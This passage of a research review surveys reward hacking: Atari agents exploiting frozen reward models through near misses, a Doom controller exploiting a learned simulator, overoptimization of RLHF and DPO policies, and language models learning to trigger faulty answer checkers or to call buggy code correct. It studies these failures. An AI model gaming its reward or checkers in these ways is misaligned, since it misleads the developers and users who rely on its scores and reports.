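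Krakovna's public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes the three exploits in video captions. In Hero, the agent fired shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it seemed to start grabbing a key but didn't grab it. In the detective game Private Eye, it did things that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but didn't.

Ibarz and colleagues traced these loopholes to rewards with imprecise timing. Each clip lasted 25 steps, and the comparisons constrained only the clip's total reward. Suppose the agent leaps toward the key at step 12 of a clip and takes it at step 15. One reward model might give a point for the leap and another a point for the key, but the clip's total is one either way, so both models fit the comparison equally well. Rewarding the leap does no harm as long as leaps usually end with the key, but a new agent trained on that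 reward model can collect the point repeatedly by leaping and missing.

Only clips of near misses would correct the error, and an agent that plays well produces few of them. When comparisons continued during training, an agent that started to exploit near misses would produce those clips. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. In some of the other runs, the real score fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong.

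Continued feedback helped less when the labelers wanted something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a labeler marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from letting the ball past and getting an easy hit when play restarted. These labels amount to a shaped reward, with the same risk of loops as the bonus for riding a bicycle toward its goal.

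### A learned copy of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) replaced the game itself with a learned simulator. The game was a level of the shooter Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The reward was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use the player's action and what had happened so far to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. These predictions made up a playable imitation of the level. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 weights entirely inside the imitation and tested it in the real game.

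In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imitation monsters from firing at all in some games. In others, it moved so that fireballs disappeared as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The predicting network had learned from random play, and the controller steered it into situations where its predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal state, much as the adversary could run KataGo's network while planning its moves.

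This resembles exploiting a simulator bug, although no one had written faulty code. It also resembles exploiting a reward model, because the network that predicted the player's death in effect computed the reward.

The remedy was to make the imitation more random. A setting called the temperature controlled how often the network produced something other than its most likely prediction. The table shows average survival times, in steps, for controllers trained at different temperatures.

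| Temperature | In the learned copy | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player survives for about 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned simulator had learned nothing useful for the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game. Raising the temperature further added so much randomness that the simulator became too hard to learn from.

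The first row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. Ha and Schmidhuber found that at a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so any policy would have scored well. The gap between the two columns therefore includes both exploits that the controller found and dangers that the learned simulator left out, and the experiment does not separate them.

Later work treats the problem as general. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of training inside learned simulators. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned simulator as exploitable if it and the real environment rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and derives the corresponding result for reward hacking as a special case. However, an exploitable simulator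 need not cause trouble in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when an agent swung up a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper attributed this to planning only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gave errors little time to build up.

### How well these results foreshadowed RLHF

These experiments probably gave the best warning about RLHF of any results from games. The Atari experiments had a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons and a policy optimized against it, and Ibarz and colleagues also started from imitation. They saw the same pattern that researchers later found in language models, where optimizing a fixed reward model improves the true reward only "for some initial period" (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). The robot hand was an early case of a policy that gained approval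 by misleading its evaluators.

The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduced a graph from the frozen-model experiment and recommended giving feedback throughout training. According to the agenda, better reward models could in principle solve reward gaming, but whether this would work in practice was "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

The evidence was thin, though. Freezing the reward model seriously hurt performance in three of nine Atari games, and the published graphs show one training run for each. Those three were also the games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye award points so rarely that many pairs of clips contain no points, and the reward model learns very little from such pairs. Three in nine is therefore a poor estimate of how often a frozen reward model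 fails. The Pong agents prolonged their rallies only in some runs, and Ha and Schmidhuber found their exploit in one level of one game.

Later experiments outside language gave mixed results:

- McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards can fail to train new agents from scratch, and that the severity depends on the reward model's design and the data used to fit it.
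- *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained agents on corrected rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. They performed almost optimally, but the glucose agent got worse when its training ran much longer than the training used to correct the reward.
- In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents trained on a frozen reward model matched agents trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks.

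The risk of using a frozen reward model thus depends on the task, the data and the amount of optimization. No one could have predicted from the Atari results how soon a language model would start exploiting its reward model.

The networks were also very simple. The Atari reward model had four small convolutional layers and one layer of 64 units. It had roughly 65,000 to 215,000 weights, depending on how it handled the edges of the image, which is thousands of times fewer than the smallest 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT. It was trained from scratch on a few thousand pairs of clips, while a language reward model usually starts from a network pretrained on a large amount of text. In 2018 it would have been reasonable to expect a larger, pretrained reward model to be much harder to exploit.

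However, a larger network would not have removed the ambiguity about the key. If every labeled leap ends with the key, the labels fit both explanations equally well, and a larger network can only make a better guess. A small policy can also find a loophole, as the Doom controller did with 1,088 weights. These are reasons to expect the general problem to persist at larger scale, though they do not show how severe it would be.

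The particular exploits were less informative about chatbots. A chatbot usually receives its reward only at the end of a reply, so it cannot collect points for near misses along the way. The game agents also had no KL anchor. The learning algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues used included a term that favored the expert's actions, but it applied only to situations in the expert's recorded games. The agent therefore received no penalty for acting unlike the expert in new situations, where the reward model was most likely to be wrong.

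## Experiments on language models optimized against a reward model

Language models optimized against a frozen reward model can go through the same rise and fall as the agents in three of the nine Atari games. Researchers have measured this curve in much more detail in language models and tested several ways to delay the fall.

### When people stopped preferring the summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how far they could push the training, they optimized a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posters.

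Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less and less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One heavily optimized policy, with a KL divergence of 250, wrote summaries that the researchers described as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies. These summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

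Tests of the project's reward models suggest why the summaries got long. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and the researchers checked whether the largest reward model used to train policies, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved versions higher. When the edit made a summary longer, the reward model scored it higher about 89% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it about as often. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it about three-quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about two-thirds of the time. For posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories, a smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end, although these posts don't ask for advice.

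The researchers also optimized summaries for ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. The learned reward was therefore a clear improvement on ROUGE, although optimizing it too much could still make summaries worse.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project.

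A policy wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the reply it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized policies against each proxy and scored the replies with both that proxy and the gold model. To make the scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average to zero.

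They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, because they had found that the penalty acted much like stopping early. In the other, best-of-n sampling, they left the policy's weights alone, generated n replies to each prompt and kept the one the proxy scored highest. The KL divergence for best-of-n depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Best-of-n therefore requires a great deal of compute long before it reaches the divergences common in reinforcement learning.

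### Two formulas for the rise and fall

For small changes to a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore measured distance by d, the square root of the divergence. They found that the gold reward R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to each experiment. In both formulas, α describes how fast the reward rises and β describes how strongly another effect reduces it. This β is unrelated to the β that weights the penalty for departing from the initial model in the RLHF objective.

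The peak is where the slope is zero. Multiplying out the first formula gives αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at

d = α/2β

The slope of the second formula is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the gold reward is β times d. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.3 in reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(2.33), or about 10.3, which corresponds to a divergence of about 106 nats and a gold reward of about 3.1. The table gives further values on the same curve.

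| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 30 | 900 | −0.6 |

The curve is quite flat around the peak, so a developer who stops at 225 nats instead of 106 loses only about a tenth of the gain. By 786 nats the policy is no better than at the start, and beyond that it is worse. The proxy's score would keep rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

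The researchers chose the formulas by trying different shapes on their data, so a good fit to that data is less impressive. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well in an experiment with n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

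### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before the gold reward started to fall. In reinforcement learning, the same α worked for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The formula for the peak's location has β inside an exponential, so a small reduction in β moves the peak a long way. If β in the example above fell from 0.3 to 0.25, the peak would move from 106 to about 400 nats, and the gold reward at the peak would rise from 3.1 to 5.0.

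More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training a reward model on the same comparisons four times did not help.

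Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The researchers optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger policy gained less because it started with a higher score, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is surprising if we think of a larger policy as a stronger optimizer that should find more of the proxy's errors, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

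Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the methods look much more alike. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human labelers, who judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality when the average reward was the same, even though the policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved further from the initial policy.

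### Noise and unfamiliar replies

Gao and colleagues interpreted α and β using two versions of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In the first version, the proxy's score is the true quality plus random noise. Picking high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

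variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the noise in the proxy score has the same variance as the true quality, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above is on average 2 points better. This kind of noise makes the proxy score overstate the improvement, but true quality still rises with the score. The researchers connected this overstatement to α because α was smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score.

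Such noise can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. The researchers explained the fall by the second version, in which optimization takes the policy outside the range of replies the reward model was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may learn that length is always good, even though answers past some length only get more tedious. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They expected β to come mostly from this kind of failure, and took its decrease with larger proxies as a sign that those proxies were more reliable on unfamiliar replies.

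The results fit this interpretation, but the researchers point out that noise with a different distribution could also make the gold reward fall. It matters which explanation is right, because fresh comparisons of the policy's latest replies should help if the cause is unfamiliar replies but do little if it is noise present from the start.

### Several reward models instead of one

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any reply on which their scores disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes tests of groups of five reward models trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of their training data. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels because human labelers often disagree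 at about that rate.

The experiments compared three ways to combine the five scores. The simplest was to average them. Worst-case optimization used the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization used the average minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance.

Suppose four reward models give a reply 1 point, and a fifth gives it 6 because of a flaw. Another reply gets 1.8 from all five.

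| Reply | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model overrates it | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All five agree | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The average favors the overrated reply, and the two cautious methods favor the other one.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither cautious method showed any overoptimization. Optimizing against the ensembles instead of a single reward model raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

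Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered the final score. Most of the benefit came from the first four reward models, and larger reward models or more data added further gains.

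An ensemble can only detect errors that its members don't share. If all five members had learned from the same comparisons to prefer longer answers, they would all score a long, tedious answer highly, and all three methods would reward it. Most of the tests used reward models with only 44 million parameters, so they don't show how often much larger models share errors.

### Retraining between rounds

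Another remedy is to retrain the reward model from time to time, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k of these gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd log k. In the earlier example, with d = 10.3, the final gold reward would be 3.1 with one round, 5.2 with two, 6.5 with three and 7.4 with four. Each extra round helps less than the one before. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. The researchers expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

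Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter proxy reward models. In each round, the gold model compared new pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at divergences above about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original policy each time kept positive gold scores even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

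Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, that reward model had four times as much data as the first, which would help even without new kinds of replies. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than the first, with no more data. Comparisons of the policy's recent replies therefore seem to help even without extra data.

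Restarting each round from the original policy worked best. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered; its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model could not easily undo what the policy had already learned, partly because the policy's replies had become much less varied, which left it fewer alternatives to learn from.

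The diminishing gains look roughly like the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' prediction, but the comparison is loose because their calculation has each round continue from the previous one, which is the method that failed here. Developers who retrain should probably also return to an earlier policy, or at least stop each round before the gold score starts to fall. With real labelers, they would have to pay for new judgments to find that point.

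### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. It turns around the formula for the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, to find the reward that would make a particular policy the best one. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) gives this implied reward as

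r(x, y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

Here π is the policy under training, ρ is the reference policy and β is again the price of departure. When this reward goes into the loss for comparisons, the last term cancels, because both replies answer the same prompt. For a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − β log(π(b)/ρ(b)) )

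Training can therefore adjust the policy directly. Since there is no separate proxy to exploit, one might expect the problem of overoptimization to disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. With all three methods, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. When β was low, most of the largest models performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest.

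The smallest models did worst and started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In direct methods the policy also takes the place of the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model as well. These results therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters.

The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, but a quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results support a rise and fall more strongly than they support either exact formula.

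Rafailov and colleagues attributed the problem to the comparisons leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, which the reference policy gives equally often. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and the unjudged reply 98% of the time. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three direct methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

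A version of DPO that discourages long replies still overoptimized. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's implied reward predicted the preferred reply during training had little or no relationship to how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) examined a related problem in DPO and IPO, in which training pushes the probabilities of replies too far, and found some indicators that reliably predicted declining performance.

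### How much optimization the data can support

The effect of the number of comparisons had looked irregular in 2022, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 8,192.

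This result also follows from a simple model in which the quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can improve by at most σ√(2K) on average, whatever information it has about the replies. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the policy has no information about the quality of any others, so its improvement is also limited to about σ√(2 log 2M) if every reply could answer every prompt. The lower of the two limits applies. Moving further from the starting point helps until the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, and after that it only increases the risk of overoptimization.

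The model suggests that developers should increase the allowed divergence in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. The model also implies that additional data become less valuable very quickly. If the fitted curve continued, getting the same improvement again as from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion.

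The evidence is stronger for the general shape than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, but plain log M explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The researchers tested best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled replies, but left policy training for future work. Since reinforcement learning uses many more nats for the same improvement, developers can't apply this budget to it directly.

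### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

Many developers now use a language model as a judge that compares two replies and writes a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied such judges in creative writing. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and had learned from Reddit votes on stories. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its preferences, then used the judges' verdicts to train policies with a version of DPO that kept generating new replies for the judge to compare.

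Some judges wrote their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak score from the gold model. The researchers also trained policies with versions of a reasoning judge saved at several stages of its training. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

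Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well. The newer results cast doubt on this, at least for judges built differently. A test on human-written stories doesn't include the unusual stories that a policy learns to write for a particular judge. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning itself caused the damage.

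Some policies still declined late in training, although their judges compared new replies throughout, because the judges never changed. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a policy of the same size peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501. By then, a policy whose judge was the same model without any specialized training had a higher rating, 542.

Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Policy size may matter more here than it did in 2022. With the reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320, while the two smallest were still near their best after 460. The larger policies may have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the comparison with the 2022 result is inexact because the researchers measured this in steps rather than KL divergence.

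### A gold model is not a person

All these gold-model experiments measure how highly another neural network scores a policy's outputs. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues tested, even a policy at its peak gold score began 94% of its stories with the same line. When they had a different, much larger language model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The gold model's clear ranking may therefore partly reflect its own biases.

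A gold model and its proxies may also make the same mistakes, because they often have similar designs and learned from similar text. If both overrate confident answers, the policy can become more and more confident while both scores rise, and this will be recorded as an improvement. Gao and colleagues warned that correlations between reward models might keep their results from applying to real labelers.

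Stiennon and colleagues saw the same decline when people judged the outputs, so it is not just a product of using a gold model. But people can also approve of bad results, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues cited that case and noted that their experiment leaves out this source of overoptimization, because the gold score is correct by definition. The peaks in these experiments therefore probably overestimate how far developers can safely optimize.

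The formulas may also become inaccurate for more capable policies. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and cautioned against extrapolating to systems that could.

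## Experiments on language models rewarded by automatic checkers

The gold-model experiments suggest that a policy will eventually exploit a fixed reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can do without reward models, and since 2024 many have trained language models on rewards from programs that check final answers or run tests. This looks like a return to the kind of reward that worked so well in Go. Experiments from 2026 show that the reliability of such rewards, and whether a policy can directly manipulate them, depend heavily on the checker, though *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) expresses a common view in calling them "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy".

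### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

DeepSeek's engineers used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, partly because they had seen reward hacking with neural reward models. They also wanted to avoid retraining a reward model, which would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training (*DeepSeek-R1*).

DeepSeek's engineers trained for much longer on rule-computed rewards than on reward models. R1-Zero trained on rule-computed rewards for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, the engineers used reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The two runs had different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison.

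Relying on rules also limited what the models could practice. The engineers left out mathematical proofs because proofs are hard to check. Their science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so random guessing would have earned the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. For tasks without a reliable rule, such as writing, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

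### Passing tests and winning games

Fixed rules determine the result of both a Go game and a test suite. Winning is the purpose of a Go program, but passing tests is only evidence that a program is correct, because it shows that the program gave the right output on the inputs somebody chose to test. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

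A program that gives the wrong output on 1% of possible inputs would pass three randomly chosen tests 97% of the time and a hundred tests 37% of the time. Adding tests catches more accidental mistakes, but it will never catch a program that stores the expected outputs.

DeepSeek made this kind of cheating harder by hiding its tests from the policy. R1-Zero trained on each question an average of 1.6 times and wrote 16 answers each time, for a total of about 26 answers per question. That is probably too few to work out a question's hidden tests by trial and error. The policy could still learn a habit that is rewarded across thousands of questions, such as ignoring rare cases that tests seldom cover.

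For some contest problems the official tests were not public, so DeepSeek's engineers had an older language model write programs that generated new ones. They discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept tests that exposed known incorrect solutions. This can catch mistakes that earlier programmers made, but a policy in training may make different ones. Weak tests are also common elsewhere. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan, which found that 28.5% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect fix.

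Go programs also had opponents that gained from their mistakes during training. When a language model writes code with a bug that the tests miss, the bug may go unnoticed until people use the code after training. Checking only the final answer to a math problem leaves a similar gap, because faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward. A formal proof checker is closer to the rules of Go because any proof it accepts is valid, but the formal statement must still match what people wanted to prove.

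Bottman and Oblomkov showed how tests that miss bugs can train a model to claim that buggy code is correct. They trained models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, as if the tests had missed every bug. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. Before this training, one of the models found such an input in 73.5% of its attempts. If both rewards are 1, that model earns 1 for calling a buggy function correct, but an average of 0.735 for looking for the bug.

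The researchers predicted that honest answers would survive if the success rate times r/b was above 1, which for this model means r must be at least 1.36 times b. No run above that threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. But raising r too far caused the opposite error. When the product was 3, both code models they tested called about half of the correct functions buggy.

### Why random errors do little harm

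Most of the experiments below use the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a checker accepts 4 of 16 answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If it accepts all 16, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no learning signal from that question.

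Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when the checker makes mistakes. They define

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

and let w be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In a simplified model of training, w changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the policy improves whenever J is above zero. A checker that gets 20% of both correct and wrong answers wrong has a J of 0.6. The policy learns more slowly from it than from a perfect checker but ends up in the same place. In the researchers' tests on Python tasks with artificial noise, a model with 3 billion parameters improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

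In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured in more detail how much noise harms training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others using the correct test results. In their main experiment, the training program sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so with an error rate of e the average update is 1 − 2e times the correct one. At 20% noise, the average update is 60% as large and points in the same direction.

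Without noise, the model's average score was 0.890. With up to 20% noise it stayed within one percentage point of this, at 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. The researchers ran each setting only three to six times, and at 20% noise the true loss could plausibly be almost three points. At a rate of 10%, reversing results for single answers or single tests appeared to do more damage than reversing whole groups.

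Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a question came up, and they note that this does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. They also used language models to predict the test results. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter predictor and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for training on real tests. These were single runs, and the two predictors differed in how often they were wrong and in the kinds of mistakes they made.

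### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers at random. The policy cannot raise that percentage, so it can earn more reward only by getting more answers right. Now suppose another checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, those that contain a certain phrase. Its J starts at 0.99, higher than the first checker's, but falls to zero once the policy has learned to include the phrase every time, because the checker then accepts all its wrong answers. The equation from Rad and colleagues still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the initial error rates no longer predict the outcome.

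Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Models from two families improved from about 20% correct to 90% when trained with a perfect checker. The researchers then added errors to the checker, one kind at a time.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
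| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The two words had different effects because the models learned a style of answer along with each word. Answers that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct arithmetic. Once every answer earned the reward, the reward no longer pushed the models to improve, but they kept the skill they had. With "python", they learned to write something that looked like code and then make up its output, so training rewarded answers that skipped the calculation.

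When a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, training rewards the model for avoiding whatever causes the rejection. In an extreme test on two models, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both still got better at arithmetic.

When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but final accuracy was lower. Egashira and colleagues suspect that the one-sided error taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

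Using a perfect checker in one step out of ten mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving too early. In a run that had collapsed, the researchers had to use it in every other step. The models usually kept triggering the faulty checker but learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

### A checker that reads the last two digits

The experimental task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker compared only the last two digits of the answer with the correct ones. Each prompt contained a hint that began wrongly but ended correctly, so copying it earned the same reward as doing the task. The researchers first trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker would accept, and 40% wrong answers that it would reject.

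After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, even though a copied hint never received a higher reward than a correct answer. According to the paper's analysis, training reinforces each kind of accepted answer in proportion to how common it already is, so wrong answers that the checker accepts are reinforced more as their share grows. An update that makes correct answers more likely can also make these wrong answers more likely, because the two share features.

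The result therefore depends on the starting mixture. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were wrong. The language model started with equal shares of correct answers and accepted errors, so that experiment shows how far exploitation can spread once it is common, but not how easily it starts.

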